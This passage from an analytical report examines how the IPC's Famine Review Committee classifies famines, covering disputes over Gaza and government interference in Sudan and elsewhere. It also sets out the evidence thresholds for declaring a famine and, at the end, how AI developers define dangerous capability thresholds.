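Israel rejected the classification the same day. Its foreign ministry said there was no famine and that the findings rested on "Hamas lies laundered through organisations with vested interests", according to L'Orient Today's *Israel rejects IPC report, says 'no famine in Gaza'* (2025). The IPC published a formal reply to its critics on 30 August. In September, the foreign ministry and COGAT, the Israeli defence body that controls supplies entering Gaza, published *Politics Disguised as Science* (2025), which argued that this reply had introduced new problems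 without resolving the old ones.

The IPC's 2019 manual already set a 15 percent malnutrition threshold for arm measurements, so the ministry was wrong to claim, in its best-known charge, that the IPC had cut the threshold from 30 percent to 15 for this report alone. The 30 percent figure belongs to a different test. According to an annex to the committee's report, analysts also used the arm measure in South Sudan in 2020, in Sudan in 2024 and in every earlier review of Gaza. The annex's claim that the threshold had stood for "almost a decade" is a slight exaggeration, because the manual it cites was six years old.

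A narrower version of the objection is stronger. The committee concedes in its report that a figure above 15 percent does not alone distinguish Phase 5 from Phase 4, so analysts need other evidence about what is causing the malnutrition. They had plenty of it in Gaza, but the arm measurements came from non-random samples, and the converted threshold was itself close to the line between the two phases. These data could support only the reasonable-evidence grade, which the committee gave.

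Israel also accused the IPC of ignoring its own death-rate criterion. That is inaccurate, since the committee considered deaths at length, but the death rate is the weakest part of its finding because it didn't estimate how many deaths went unrecorded. Without a survey of deaths, critics can't show that the true rate was below the threshold either. The best way to settle the matter would have been to let an independent team carry out a survey, and the committee had asked for safe access to collect such data.

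The complaint about Hamas applies to much less of the evidence. The health ministry in Gaza, which is part of the Hamas-run administration, supplied the counts of malnutrition deaths. The hunger figures came from household surveys, and the arm measurements came from relief organisations. Discarding the ministry's counts would leave the committee with less evidence on deaths, but it wouldn't show that few people were dying. The committee's record also doesn't suggest that it was eager to declare a famine, since it had turned down FEWS NET's analysis 15 months earlier.

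Israeli officials also pointed to a large inflow of food in the weeks before the report. This counts more against the projection than against the finding for July and early August. The committee took into account Israel's approval of commercial deliveries on 5 August but expected it to have little effect, partly because many people could not afford the food on sale. It also noted that people who have been starving for months need more than a normal diet to recover.

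### What happened to the classification in December

The IPC's December 2025 analysis found no part of the Gaza Strip in famine and placed the whole Strip in Phase 4. It attributed the change to better conditions since August, after the October ceasefire had let in more food and aid. This was a new classification for a later period. It did not retract the August finding, although de Zwarte and colleagues use that word.

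Every IPC classification covers a specific period, and the August one covered 1 July to 15 August. To retract it, the IPC would have had to conclude that Gaza Governorate was not in famine during those weeks. A later improvement neither shows that nor confirms the August finding, and the doubts about the death rate remain. In December the IPC warned of a risk of famine if fighting resumed and supplies stopped.

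### Issuing and lifting a warning in Baidoa

In September 2026, the IPC issued a similar warning for displaced people in Baidoa, southern Somalia. According to IPC's *Somalia* (2026), nearly 26,000 of them were likely to be in catastrophe between October and December. Analysts did not project famine for the area, but they saw a risk of it in a plausible worst case, in which El Niño brought more severe flooding and displaced more people.

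By November that had not happened. Analysts had collected new data on food, malnutrition, deaths and displacement since August, and the IPC lifted the warning in a second bulletin, also titled *Somalia* (2026). It kept the displaced population classified in Phase 4 until the end of December. It also raised its estimate of acute malnutrition among children across Somalia by 7,000 cases, so the end of the famine risk did not mean the country was recovering.

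The warning was easy to review because it named the event that would make famine possible and the period in which it might happen. Lifting the warning did not make it a false alarm, since most worst cases never occur. A better test is how often famine follows across many warnings. The World Peace Foundation's table lists risk-of-famine findings for six places up to 2024. In two of them, Gaza and South Sudan's Unity State, the committee later found a famine, at least a year after the first warning. Six places are too few to show whether the IPC warns too readily, especially since missing data may explain why some of the other four never received a famine classification.

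## Who decides on a famine, and how governments interfere

Most famine findings begin in a working group led by the affected country's government. In 2024, Sudan's government used that position to delay a finding about Zamzam, a camp in North Darfur with around 500,000 people. The Famine Review Committee still made the finding, because the IPC's rules let another organisation bring it the case without the government's agreement.

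### From the working group to the committee

A technical working group brings together government ministries, UN agencies and relief organisations. The IPC puts governments in charge because relief work needs their support, according to Reuters' *The world's hunger watchdog warned of catastrophe in Sudan. Famine struck anyway*. The group works by consensus, and UN News' explainer *What is famine?* says all the partners must agree on a conclusion before the committee verifies it.

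Although the consensus requirement, taken literally, would let any member block a famine finding, a breakdown in consensus is itself a reason for a review, so an open refusal sends the case to the committee. A government that wants to avoid a finding does better to postpone the discussion, keep inconvenient data out of it, or steer the group towards a milder conclusion. A "risk of famine" statement does not start a review.

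Any of the IPC's partner organisations can also request a review by the Famine Review Committee. FEWS NET follows IPC rules, so it must request one and cannot publish its own famine finding until the committee has examined it.

The IPC's central office, the Global Support Unit, convenes the committee for each case. FEWS NET says the committee has four to six specialists who know the kind of crisis under review and whom others see as objective about the result. IPC's *Conclusions and Recommendations for Pibor County* (2020) lists the five who reviewed a famine in South Sudan: Haan, two university professors, the director of a centre on humanitarian work and a scientist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Jose Lopez, who ran the IPC's global programme, chaired the review, and Santana lists Lopez as chair again for Sudan in 2024. The members do not depend on the government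 they are judging, but the committee is less independent of the IPC. A chair from outside the IPC would make the committee's independence easier to defend.

Before the members meet, a team of technical experts checks the existing analysis and identifies the questions that need answers. The members then review all the available evidence and can ask the working group for more. FEWS NET says the whole process usually takes two to three weeks.

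The committee presents its conclusions to the working group and the IPC's steering committee, and the government receives them too. The working group may then change its own analysis, and the IPC publishes both reports. A government can disagree in public but can't stop the IPC from publishing the committee's report. If it declines to declare a famine, a UN body or a relief organisation may do so.

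### How Sudan's government delayed the Zamzam finding

Sudan's army-backed government has been at war since April 2023 with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group. Much of the aid for Darfur had to cross RSF territory, and the government feared that a famine declaration would force it to open a border crossing from Chad. Masri and colleagues reported that the government's UN ambassador called the crossing a "Pandora's box" that would let in weapons for the RSF.

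In January 2024 the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) measured the arms of 659 randomly chosen children in Zamzam and found almost 25 percent acutely malnourished, well above the famine threshold of 15 percent for that test. Even if clustering doubled the variance, the range from sampling error would be only about 20 to 30 percent. January is soon after the harvest, when malnutrition in Sudan is usually lowest. The survey also found alarming death rates.

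MSF published these results in February. The government, which headed the working group, refused to accept them. Ibrahim Khatir, the head of North Darfur's health ministry, told Reuters that the numbers were exaggerated and that aid organisations complained "to the world to get more support." MSF defended its statistics.

In March the IPC announced that it had too little data to update its map of Sudan. It issued a short alert and promised a full analysis in May. Sudanese officials then resisted the update, according to internal IPC messages that Reuters saw, and the group missed its deadline.

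MSF had meanwhile screened about 47,000 of the camp's 66,000 children to decide who needed treatment, and one in three was malnourished. The screening was not a random sample, but it covered most of the children. Even if all 19,000 unscreened children had been well nourished, the malnutrition rate among all the camp's children would have been about 24 percent.

The working group's June update placed Zamzam in Phase 4, estimated that 10 percent of its people were in Phase 5, and listed it among 14 areas at risk of famine. The update did not mention MSF's survey. Because the group had agreed only that there was a risk of famine, the committee had nothing to review.

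FEWS NET (2024) had been warning of possible famine in Sudan since March. By June its analysts had concluded that Zamzam was past the thresholds, and FEWS NET asked for a review on the day the working group's update appeared. The committee examined both analyses, as IPC's *Famine in Sudan* explains. On 1 August, nearly seven months after MSF had measured the children, it confirmed a famine in the camp.

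The committee judged MSF's data statistically valid. It also used satellite images in which Reuters had counted new graves around the camp. ABC News' *Famine conditions in Sudan's North Darfur are likely to continue through October* quotes the committee's finding that malnutrition and deaths had both passed their thresholds, which was enough for the reasonable-evidence grade. In Gaza a year later, the missing data were those on deaths.

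Reuters supplied part of the evidence and then wrote the main account of the delay, so it is not a neutral source. But FEWS NET gives the same order of events, saying that it reached its own conclusion in June and the committee confirmed it afterwards.

During the review, Sudan's agriculture minister, Abubakr al-Bushra, wrote to Lopez that a famine finding could lead to stolen aid and a wider war. Lopez replied on 4 July that these concerns "go beyond the purpose and objectives of a Famine Review". Lopez was right, because a government's fears about what follows a famine finding, even if well founded, have no bearing on how many children are malnourished.

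The IPC shares some responsibility for the delay. In August 2023 its analysts had put the area around Zamzam in Phase 4 and predicted that the coming harvest would improve it to Phase 3. Daniel Maxwell, a member of the committee, told Reuters that the IPC had paid too little attention to conflict in its methods. The Global Support Unit could also have started a review itself once MSF published its survey. The case reached the committee four months later, and only because FEWS NET requested a review.

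On 22 November 2024 the IPC announced a rule requiring its own experts to take over a government-led analysis within two weeks if evidence points to famine and there are exceptional circumstances, such as interference or delay. Had the rule existed in February 2024, the experts could have taken over late that month and, after a three-week review, produced a finding on Zamzam that spring. But someone at the IPC would still have had to decide that MSF's survey pointed to famine, and a cautious official could have waited for a second survey.

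### A second finding over the government's objections

In October 2024 the government temporarily halted the working group's next analysis. When work resumed, the group again did not conclude that there was a famine. The committee reported that the group had left out key malnutrition data, according to RTÉ's *Famine spreads to five regions of Sudan, hunger monitor says*.

On 23 December, the day before the committee's report came out, the government suspended its participation in the IPC. It accused the IPC of issuing "unreliable reports that undermine Sudan's sovereignty and dignity". The suspension did not delay publication. The committee found famine in Zamzam and two nearby camps, Abu Shouk and al-Salam, and among residents and displaced people in the western Nuba Mountains. It projected famine in five more areas by May 2025 and listed 17 others at risk.

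The agriculture minister wrote to the committee on the day of the suspension. The minister complained that the report lacked up-to-date malnutrition data, even though the government's own working group had excluded some. The minister also wrote that the growing season had gone well. The IPC agreed that above-average rain had helped farmers who could reach their fields, but added that displaced people in camps were unlikely to gain much from the harvest, and three of the five famine areas were camps.

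JURIST's *Sudan rejects IPC famine report backed by UN* (2024) reports that Sudan's government also said the IPC should have consulted a government team before publishing. The government had already had more say than a consultation would have given it, because it had led one of the analyses the committee was reviewing.

Overruling a government can hinder the aid response, though. The Korea Times' *Global hunger monitor says famine in war-torn Sudan is spreading* cites at least a dozen aid workers and diplomats who said relations with the government worsened after the August finding. They accused the government of slowing the aid response, and several said it discouraged relief groups from working in Darfur. The backlog of visa applications rose steeply, although the government has said in the past that it approves most visas. In October the government pressed the UN to remove its top aid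 official for Darfur, who had travelled there without authorisation, and the UN complied. The best argument for working by consensus is that a government that loses a dispute over a famine still controls the roads and the permits.

The IPC went on publishing without the government's approval. The *Global Report on Food Crises*, a yearly survey that draws on IPC data, noted in its *GRFC 2025 September Update* (2025) that the government "did not endorse" Sudan's figures. In November 2025 the IPC found famine in the city of El Fasher and in Kadugli, in South Kordofan. El Fasher was one of the five areas the committee had named in its projection almost a year earlier. In May 2026 the IPC published another national analysis, which put two in five Sudanese in Phase 3 or worse, according to WFP's *Risk of Famine persists* (2026).

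### Pressure in Ethiopia, South Sudan, Myanmar and Yemen

Ethiopia's government was more successful in shutting the IPC out. In June 2021 the IPC found more than 350,000 people in Phase 5 in Tigray, a northern region where paramilitary forces were fighting the central government. The World Peace Foundation lists the committee's result as a risk of famine, not a famine. The government disputed the method and conclusions, and the IPC published the report with a note that the government had not endorsed it. Ethiopia later expelled seven senior UN officials and blocked further IPC access. Masri and colleagues found that the IPC had carried out no further analysis there by late 2024, although a government official said talks had begun. The *GRFC 2025 September Update* still had no agreed figures for Ethiopia.

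In South Sudan the dispute moved much faster. On 17 November 2020 the working group's partners could not agree on how many people were in Phase 5 in six counties and asked the Global Support Unit for a quality check. Its reviewers saw that some figures for one county, Pibor, exceeded the Phase 5 thresholds. They activated the Famine Review Committee two days after the request.

The working group had put all of Pibor in Phase 4, but the committee split the county in two and classified the west, where about three-quarters of the people lived, as "Famine Likely". In a survey there, 33 percent of households were at the most severe level of hunger, and a mass screening in three of the four western districts had found 21.4 percent of children malnourished by arm measurement. There was almost no evidence on deaths. Nobody had surveyed households about them, and the floodwater was too high for anyone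 to count graves. The committee thought it plausible that deaths among young children had passed the threshold, given the hunger, measles and malaria.

The committee left the eastern half unclassified because the main survey had not gone there. South Sudan's government refused to endorse the result, but the committee had already given its answer.

Myanmar's military rulers stopped the process much earlier. Reuters' *Post-Coup Myanmar* reports that the military detained several food-security researchers in 2023 and that its representatives warned aid workers not to release data on hunger. The military also blocked a national nutrition survey, so the most recent one dated from 2015 and 2016. The IPC completed three detailed analyses and published none of them. In late 2024 it took its assessment of Myanmar off its public map because it feared for the researchers. One of the unpublished reports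 estimated that 14.4 million people, about a quarter of the population, were dangerously short of food. A diplomat told Reuters that the secrecy made it harder to raise money for aid.

In Yemen, the pressure was in the opposite direction. In 2023 the Houthi rebels who control the north wanted more aid and hand-picked people to survey households, according to three World Food Programme sources. A member of the working group told Masri and colleagues that the Houthis then pressed the IPC to classify many towns as food emergencies even though people there could reach food and markets, and also described threats against IPC members. The Houthis deny any pressure and say that the World Food Programme chose half of the data collectors.

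A global IPC team reviewed the data and found that it overstated hunger. The IPC did not publish the Houthi-led analysis. It did not publish its own assessment either, for security reasons, so the check prevented a false alarm but left donors without a better estimate.

### The risk of depending on one funder

FEWS NET had taken the decision on Zamzam away from Sudan's government, but FEWS NET itself depends on a government. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) founded it in 1985, as Michigan Public notes, and the United States has funded it since.

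In December 2024, the same week as the committee's second Sudan report, FEWS NET published a warning of famine in north Gaza. The US ambassador to Israel, Jack Lew, publicly called it irresponsible. He argued that only 7,000 to 15,000 civilians remained there, while FEWS NET had assumed 65,000 to 75,000. US officials asked for a retraction, and FEWS NET withdrew the report.

The objection had some merit. If fewer people remain, the same deliveries provide more food per person. But the same number of deaths would also mean a higher death rate, so a smaller population does not by itself make a famine less likely. This kind of dispute suits an outside panel, or a corrected report that gives both population figures. Instead, the funder that raised the objection got the report withdrawn. The committee's own alert about north Gaza, issued the month before, stayed in place.

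A month later the new US administration froze foreign aid, and FEWS NET stopped work and took its website offline. It was publishing again by August 2025, when it commented on the Gaza famine. The aid freeze caused this gap without anyone having to dispute a finding. During those months, FEWS NET, which had forced the Zamzam review, could not have asked for another one.

The IPC is less exposed to one government's funding cuts because several Western governments fund it, but it relies on surveys that other organisations pay for. IFPRI's *When crises disappear from view* (2026) describes how funding cuts have reduced survey coverage in countries such as Somalia and Nigeria. A crisis can therefore go undetected even when no government is trying to hide it.

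### Which safeguards worked

These cases involve five tactics, and governments often combine them.

| Tactic | Where | What answered it | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block data | Myanmar, Sudan | Surveys by relief groups; weaker evidence rules for closed areas | No protection for researchers in Myanmar |
| Dispute the method | Sudan, Ethiopia, the US over north Gaza | The committee's own check of the data in Sudan | FEWS NET withdrew its Gaza report with no outside ruling |
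| Delay meetings | Sudan | FEWS NET's request for a review; since late 2024, the two-week takeover rule | The request came four months after MSF published |
| Withdraw | Sudan, Ethiopia | Publication without the government's endorsement | IPC analyses in Ethiopia stopped |
| Inflate need | Yemen | A second look at the data by a global IPC team | The IPC published no corrected figures |

The safeguards work well against bad judgement but poorly when closed roads prevent surveys. The committee can overrule a working group that ignores a sound survey, but its members do not measure children for malnutrition themselves. If nobody else has done so, they have little evidence to review.

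Withdrawal achieved much more in Ethiopia than in Sudan, probably because Ethiopia's government was able to keep the IPC out altogether. Sudan's government did not control most of Darfur, and MSF was already working in Zamzam.

Inflating figures differs from the other tactics because it exploits the fear of missing a famine. A system that guarded only against suppression, for example by accepting any alarming figure from a hard-to-reach place, would have given the Houthis what they wanted.

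### Whether a warring party has a veto

Jeremy Konyndyk, a former head of US disaster assistance who now leads Refugees International, told Masri and colleagues that the system unintentionally lets any warring party veto a famine declaration. He was referring to governments' seat in the working group. Critics say the need for data has a similar effect, because a party that keeps surveyors out prevents them from collecting the evidence for a famine.

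The first charge is too strong. Sudan's government led the working group, rejected the main survey, let a deadline pass and finally walked out, but the committee still found famine in August and again in December. The government's seat gave it the power to delay, and the takeover rule should shorten the delay if the IPC is willing to use it.

The charge about data is closer to the truth. In December 2024 the World Food Programme warned that parts of the capital, Khartoum, and of the central state of Al-Jazirah "may already be experiencing famine conditions". China Daily's *Sudan faces 'widening' nutrition, food crisis* (2024) reports that missing data prevented a classification. The IPC therefore could not have classified a famine in these areas even if there was one.

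Abu Shouk and al-Salam, the two camps near Zamzam, are a less clear case. In the summer of 2024 FEWS NET thought that famine was possible in both but had too little data to tell. The committee reviewed only Zamzam that August, which the Panafrican News Agency attributes to the terms of the request. In December it found famine in the other two camps as well. Conditions may have worsened after August, so the two camps may not have been in famine then, but the lack of data left both without a classification for at least four months.

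Still, a party that relies on blocking data has to keep out almost everyone. In Zamzam, one charity measuring 659 children with tapes was enough to undo the government's position. The reasonable-evidence grade makes blocking even harder, because hiding only the deaths can fail if somebody has measured hunger and malnutrition.

Dropping the requirement for data would remove what is left of the veto, but it would also remove the check that caught the exaggeration in Yemen. A better change would be to make blocking access less worthwhile. When the IPC leaves an area unclassified, it could state whether it can rule out famine there and name whoever refused access to surveyors. Donors could then treat the area as a possible famine. The statement would also distinguish areas that an army has closed from areas where a donor has stopped paying for surveys, which need different remedies. In a country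 like Myanmar, though, the IPC might not dare to publish even this statement, because the military could punish the researchers who remained.

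## The cost of waiting, and how much evidence to require

Obstructive governments are only one source of delay. In southern Somalia in 2011, analysts issued warnings for 11 months, then reported the famine within weeks of measuring it. By then about half of its victims had died.

### Eleven months of warnings in Somalia

In August 2010 Somalia had just had unusually good rains. But FEWS NET and FSNAU, the renamed Somali unit that had pioneered the IPC scale, saw that the next rainy season was likely to be poor because of La Niña, a periodic cooling of the Pacific. *2011 famine in South Somalia*, by Nur, Busili and colleagues, lists the warnings and declarations that followed.

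| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2010 | FEWS NET warns of possible harvest shortfalls by February |
| 2 November 2010 | FEWS NET advises that helping people protect their livelihoods now could soften the drought |
| 26 January 2011 | FSNAU reports failed crops and a severe water shortage |
| 15 March 2011 | FEWS NET and other agencies warn that the crisis will probably worsen |
| 20 June 2011 | FSNAU reports record food prices after a second season of poor rain |
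| 20 July 2011 | The UN declares famine in southern Bakool and Lower Shabelle |
| 3 August 2011 | The UN adds parts of Middle Shabelle and displaced people in and near Mogadishu |
| 5 September 2011 | FSNAU and FEWS NET report famine in Bay region |

The March alert predicted "localised famine conditions" in southern Somalia in the worst case, according to ENN, a network of nutrition specialists. The first declaration came four months later.

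Checchi and Robinson (2013), in *Mortality among populations of southern and central Somalia*, estimated that the emergency caused 258,000 excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected without it, between October 2010 and April 2012. Just over half were of children under five. Surveys covered only about 40 percent of these deaths, and the researchers estimated the rest with a statistical model, using data on conflict, epidemics, aid and food prices. Two other ways of setting the normal death rate, which they trusted less, gave lower totals, and the lowest estimate was 143,000.

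Edwards (2023), in *Are slow famine declarations costing lives?*, says half of the deaths in Somalia's 2011 famine came before it was declared on 20 July. Monthly figures make that plausible. *Somalia famine killed nearly 260,000 people, half of them children* (UN News, 2013) reports about 30,000 excess deaths a month from May to August 2011, which would mean about 80,000 between 1 May and 20 July. To reach half the total, another 50,000 people would have had to die in the seven months before May, or about 7,000 a month, and death rates were already rising then.

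The death criterion adds to the delay, as it did in Bay region in 2011. By the middle of that year, as many as 55 percent of young children there were acutely malnourished, far above the famine threshold for malnutrition, but a July survey found only 1.10 deaths per 10,000 people a day. The August survey found 2.17, and the famine finding followed in September. Each survey averaged deaths over roughly the previous three months. If the second period began and ended a month after the first, the rate in the newest month must have been at least 3.2 to raise the average that much. The death rate had probably passed the famine threshold well before a survey could show it.

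An earlier declaration would not have saved everyone who died before July. The World Food Programme left the south in January 2010 after attacks on its staff, and al-Shabaab, the armed Islamist group that controlled much of the area, then banned it from returning. Seal and Bailey (2013), in *The 2011 Famine in Somalia*, add that funding for southern and central Somalia had halved since 2008. But they blame politics more than logistics, because several aid organisations, including MSF and the Red Cross, kept working in al-Shabaab's territory throughout.

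### Deaths without a declaration

In 2022, after several more failed rainy seasons, the Famine Review Committee twice found a risk of famine in Somalia but never a famine. The EastAfrican's *Somalia drought killed 43,000 people last year, study shows* (2023) reports the first estimate of the toll, 43,000 deaths in 2022, half of them among children under five. UNICEF's *New study estimates that 71,000 drought-related “excess” deaths may have occurred* (2025) reports an estimate of 71,100 deaths between January 2022 and June 2024.

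The 43,000 deaths in 2022 averaged about 118 a day. In an area of 500,000 people, 100 deaths a day from all causes would be enough to reach the famine threshold. But Somalia has 17 million people, and its national death rate rose only from 0.33 to 0.38 per 10,000 a day during the year, according to UNICEF's *New study finds that 43,000 “excess deaths” may have occurred in 2022*. A crisis can kill more people than a famine does and stay below the thresholds because the deaths are spread over a larger population.

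Far fewer people died than in 2011, and UNICEF credits the government and aid agencies with narrowly averting a famine. Aid probably helped, but the two droughts differed in too many ways to tell how much. If aid did prevent a famine, the absence of a declaration was partly a success, even though tens of thousands of people died.

### What a famine finding sets in motion

A famine finding carries no legal duty and releases no money by itself, so its effect is political. Bailey (2013), in *Managing Famine Risk*, a study for the London think tank Chatham House, argues that Western donors held back in early 2011 because they feared that al-Shabaab would capture the aid. Once the UN had declared a famine, criticism for letting people starve became the greater risk to them, and they released substantial funds. Bailey also cites research on US emergency aid in which one *New York Times* article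 had a larger effect on the amount of aid than 1,500 deaths.

Money could not quickly make up for the lost months. Nur and colleagues report that treatment programmes reached 9,000 severely malnourished children a month in August 2011, up from 7,500 early in the year. About 190,000 children in Somalia needed such treatment.

A declaration does not override other laws or open roads, either. Under US law, aid workers risked up to 15 years in prison if their supplies reached al-Shabaab. In November 2011, four months after the first declaration, al-Shabaab banned another 16 aid organisations.

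Money does not always follow a classification, either. Edwards reports that donors were slow to respond when the IPC used its "Famine Likely" grade in South Sudan. FAO's *El Niño adds new hunger hotspots*, published in November 2026, tracks funding for food and nutrition aid in the five places of greatest concern: Sudan, South Sudan, Somalia, Yemen and parts of Nigeria. That funding fell from $5.1 billion in 2022 to $2.0 billion in 2025, although the committee confirmed famine in Sudan during those years.

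### Whether the bar is too high

Arif Husain, the World Food Programme's chief economist, thinks the procedure is too slow for wars. He told Edwards that surveyors in a war zone may have only a few hours there, so the IPC needs a method that gives an answer in hours, not weeks. At the peak of the Somali famine, about 1,000 excess deaths occurred each day. At that rate, about 21,000 would have occurred during a three-week review by the committee.

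Others defend the strict standard. Luca Russo, a food-crisis analyst at FAO who chaired the IPC's steering committee, warned that after a false famine declaration "people will not listen next time". Vanessa Roy of FEWS NET added that the word "famine" draws resources away from other places.

In 2012, donors and agencies were anxious not to repeat their failure in Somalia. The European Commission and at least two large charities spoke of possible famine in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, though FEWS NET expected nothing worse there than Phase 3. Parts of the Horn of Africa were already in Phase 4, and Bailey found aid workers there who thought the world had forgotten them. The Sahel did have a serious food crisis, so the money sent there was not wasted, but some of it might have done more good elsewhere.

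Roy and Emily Farr of Oxfam would keep the standard for declaring famine but have donors act earlier, in Phases 3 and 4, where countries can remain for months or years without enough help. They have the better argument for Somalia in 2011, because a faster review would have saved a few weeks, while donors had let 11 months of warnings pass. Husain's complaint applies better to Zamzam, where a government delayed the finding itself.

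Both reforms could go ahead together, since the first concerns when to use the word "famine" and the second concerns when to send food. But donors have linked these two decisions.

### How sure to be before declaring

PreventionWeb's *A dangerous delay*, which summarises a briefing on the 2011 drought, recommends acting on early warnings without waiting for certainty. A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of how much uncertainty to accept.

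Let p be the probability that an area has crossed the threshold. A false alarm costs F and a missed crossing costs L, both measured against making the right decision. Declaring is a mistake only if there is no crossing, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Staying silent is a mistake only if there is one, so its expected cost is p × L. Declaring is the cheaper choice when

p × L > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + L).

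If a missed famine does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, then F = 1 and L = 9, and the bar is 10 percent. Analysts should declare a famine whenever its probability is higher than that, even though most declarations made just above the bar would be wrong. If the two errors do equal harm, the bar is 50 percent.

The hard part is estimating L and F. L includes only the loss that a declaration would prevent. If a declaration could prevent just a third of the harm because roads are closed, L falls from 9 to 3 and the bar rises to 25 percent. F has to include the harm from future famines that people ignore because of this false alarm, which is what Russo warned about. If that raises F from 1 to 3 while L stays at 9, the bar also rises to 25 percent.

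The consequences for the person deciding may also differ from those for everyone else. Bailey found that aid officials could expect to lose their jobs for funding a response to a crisis that never came, but not for waiting until they were certain. For an official who sees F as 1 and L as 0.1, the bar for acting is 91 percent. FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) reached a similar conclusion about Somalia, that preventable emergencies will continue without incentives for early action, however good the warnings are.

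Analysts can also wait for another survey. Suppose p is 20 percent, F is 1, and a three-week survey would settle the question. Declaring now has an expected loss of 0.8. Waiting loses nothing if there is no famine and some amount D if there is one, so its expected loss is 0.2 × D. Waiting is better as long as D is below 4. With L at 9, the survey is worth waiting for unless the three-week delay would lose almost half of what a prompt declaration could save. A higher probability of famine justifies less delay. At 50 percent, D would have to be below 1.

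### Combining several indicators

Analysts rarely know p directly. They have several imperfect indicators, and the number that must agree determines how often each kind of error occurs.

Suppose three indicators each signal famine in 80 percent of areas with famine and 10 percent of areas without it, and that their errors are independent. All three will signal famine in 51.2 percent of areas with famine (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and 0.1 percent of areas without it. Exactly two will signal famine in 38.4 percent of areas with famine (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2), so a rule that requires at least two will detect about 90 percent of famines.

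The last column below gives the total cost of errors across 1,000 areas, of which 100 are in famine, with F = 1 and L = 9.

| Signals required | Famines caught | False alarms | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51% | 0.1% | 440 |
| At least two | 90% | 2.8% | 119 |
| At least one | 99% | 27.1% | 251 |

Requiring all three almost eliminates false alarms but misses 49 of the 100 famines. Requiring only two finds 38 more famines but adds 24 false alarms. With these numbers, requiring all three is the better rule only if a missed famine does less than about two-thirds as much harm as a false alarm.

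The result agrees with the 10 percent bar. The probability of a famine is about 4 percent when exactly one indicator signals famine, which is too low to declare one, and 61 percent when exactly two do.

If two indicators signal famine and nobody could measure the third, the probability of famine is 88 percent, compared with 61 percent if the third was measured and gave no signal. This difference supports the IPC's reasonable-evidence grade, which allows for a gap in the data but not for a sound measurement below the threshold.

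The calculation is only partly comparable to the IPC's method, because it treats all three indicators as signs of one hidden condition. The IPC defines famine as hunger, malnutrition and deaths together, so an area with a truly low death rate is not in famine, whatever the other two measures show. Donors can use a two-of-three rule to decide when to act, but using it to define famine would change what the word means.

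### Why indicators go wrong together

Real indicators are not independent, since an epidemic can raise malnutrition and deaths together. Suppose epidemics have this effect in 5 percent of the areas without famine, and each indicator still gives a false signal 10 percent of the time overall. The false alarm rate then rises from 2.8 to 6.2 percent under the two-of-three rule, and from 0.1 to 0.5 percent under the all-three rule.

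Shared methods cause the same problem. If one survey team visits the wrong households, its figures for hunger, malnutrition and deaths will all be wrong. When analysts infer deaths from malnutrition, as the committee did in Gaza, the figure for deaths adds little evidence beyond the figure for malnutrition.

Misses are also correlated, because fighting can stop every survey in a district at once. Because deaths rise last, the death indicator is least likely to catch a famine in its early weeks, when a response could save the most people. A rule requiring all three indicators would have failed for that reason in Bay in July 2011.

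The causes of death also interact. In Checchi and Robinson's model, when a day's wage bought less food and there was no food aid, the death rate rose by more than the sum of the two separate effects. An analyst who looks at each indicator alone can therefore underestimate the danger when several are moderately bad.

A new indicator adds the most evidence when it could be right even if the others are wrong. For example, counting graves in satellite images adds more to a household survey than giving the same families a second questionnaire. Similarly, when AI developers run several tests that share a format or a flaw, passing or failing all of them may provide little more evidence than a single result.

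### A lower bar for cheaper responses

The calculation so far is for a single decision, but aid agencies can respond in stages, and each stage has its own F and L. The figures below are invented to show how the amount of evidence required changes with F and L.

| Response | Cost if there is no famine | Loss prevented if there is | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra surveys, reserved trucks and warehouses | 0.1 | 3 | 3% |
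| Cash, seed and animal feed | 0.5 | 4.5 | 10% |
| Emergency food for the whole area | 2 | 6 | 25% |
| Public declaration of famine | 3 | 3 | 50% |

A response that agencies can stop or reuse has a low F. Food in a warehouse can go to another district, and families can use animal feed in an ordinary dry year. A declaration is harder to take back, because a false one damages trust in the next. But even a response with a low F can require strong evidence if it prevents very little harm.

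Bailey proposes a similar sequence for droughts. The first warning would release a little money for joint planning and for measures that are useful even if no crisis follows. Failed rains would trigger emergency preparations and support for livelihoods, and a second failure would trigger a further step. In Somalia this would have meant helping herders and farmers in late 2010, when FEWS NET suggested it, and preparing a large food operation by the spring. The UN could still have waited until July to use the word "famine".

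Parts of this already exist. The World Food Programme bought food early enough to set up a supply line to the Sahel six months before the 2012 crisis peaked. In November 2026 it had a plan with FAO to protect nine million people in 22 countries before the worst effects of El Niño. Seal and Bailey suggest going further, with funds that pay out when a warning reaches an agreed level, so politicians don't have to approve each payment. Bailey cautions that an agreed trigger makes early action more certain but doesn't guarantee that the action will suit the crisis.

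Stages work less well when conditions collapse suddenly. The Feinstein International Center's *Understanding famine trajectories could transform prevention efforts* contrasts South Sudan's gradual decline before its 2017 famine with a "cliff-edge" collapse in Somalia in 2011. In a collapse like that, an agency that waits for one stage to finish before preparing the next may lose the time it gained.

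A more basic objection is that the IPC already has graded warnings, including Phases 3 and 4 and "risk of famine", and donors often ignore them. Russo wanted to drop the "Famine Likely" label because it had confused people. More labels would not help unless donors agreed beforehand how they would respond to each one.

AI safety frameworks have an advantage here, because they exist to link findings to actions. OpenAI could have relaxed its early protections around Astra if further tests had shown that the model was not "Critical". But a developer cannot undo publishing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. Under the same rule, a developer would therefore withhold the weights at a much lower probability of danger than it would require before announcing that the model had crossed a threshold.

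## How AI developers define dangerous capability thresholds

Developers can estimate the chance that a model has crossed a threshold only if they have described the threshold in testable terms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each describe thresholds for biological weapons and for AI systems that speed up AI research, but they set different levels and attach different duties to them.

### The thresholds and what they trigger

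OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas in which AI could cause "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model counts as "High" if it makes an existing kind of danger significantly worse, and as "Critical" if it creates a new kind with no ready precedent.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help when connected to equipment |
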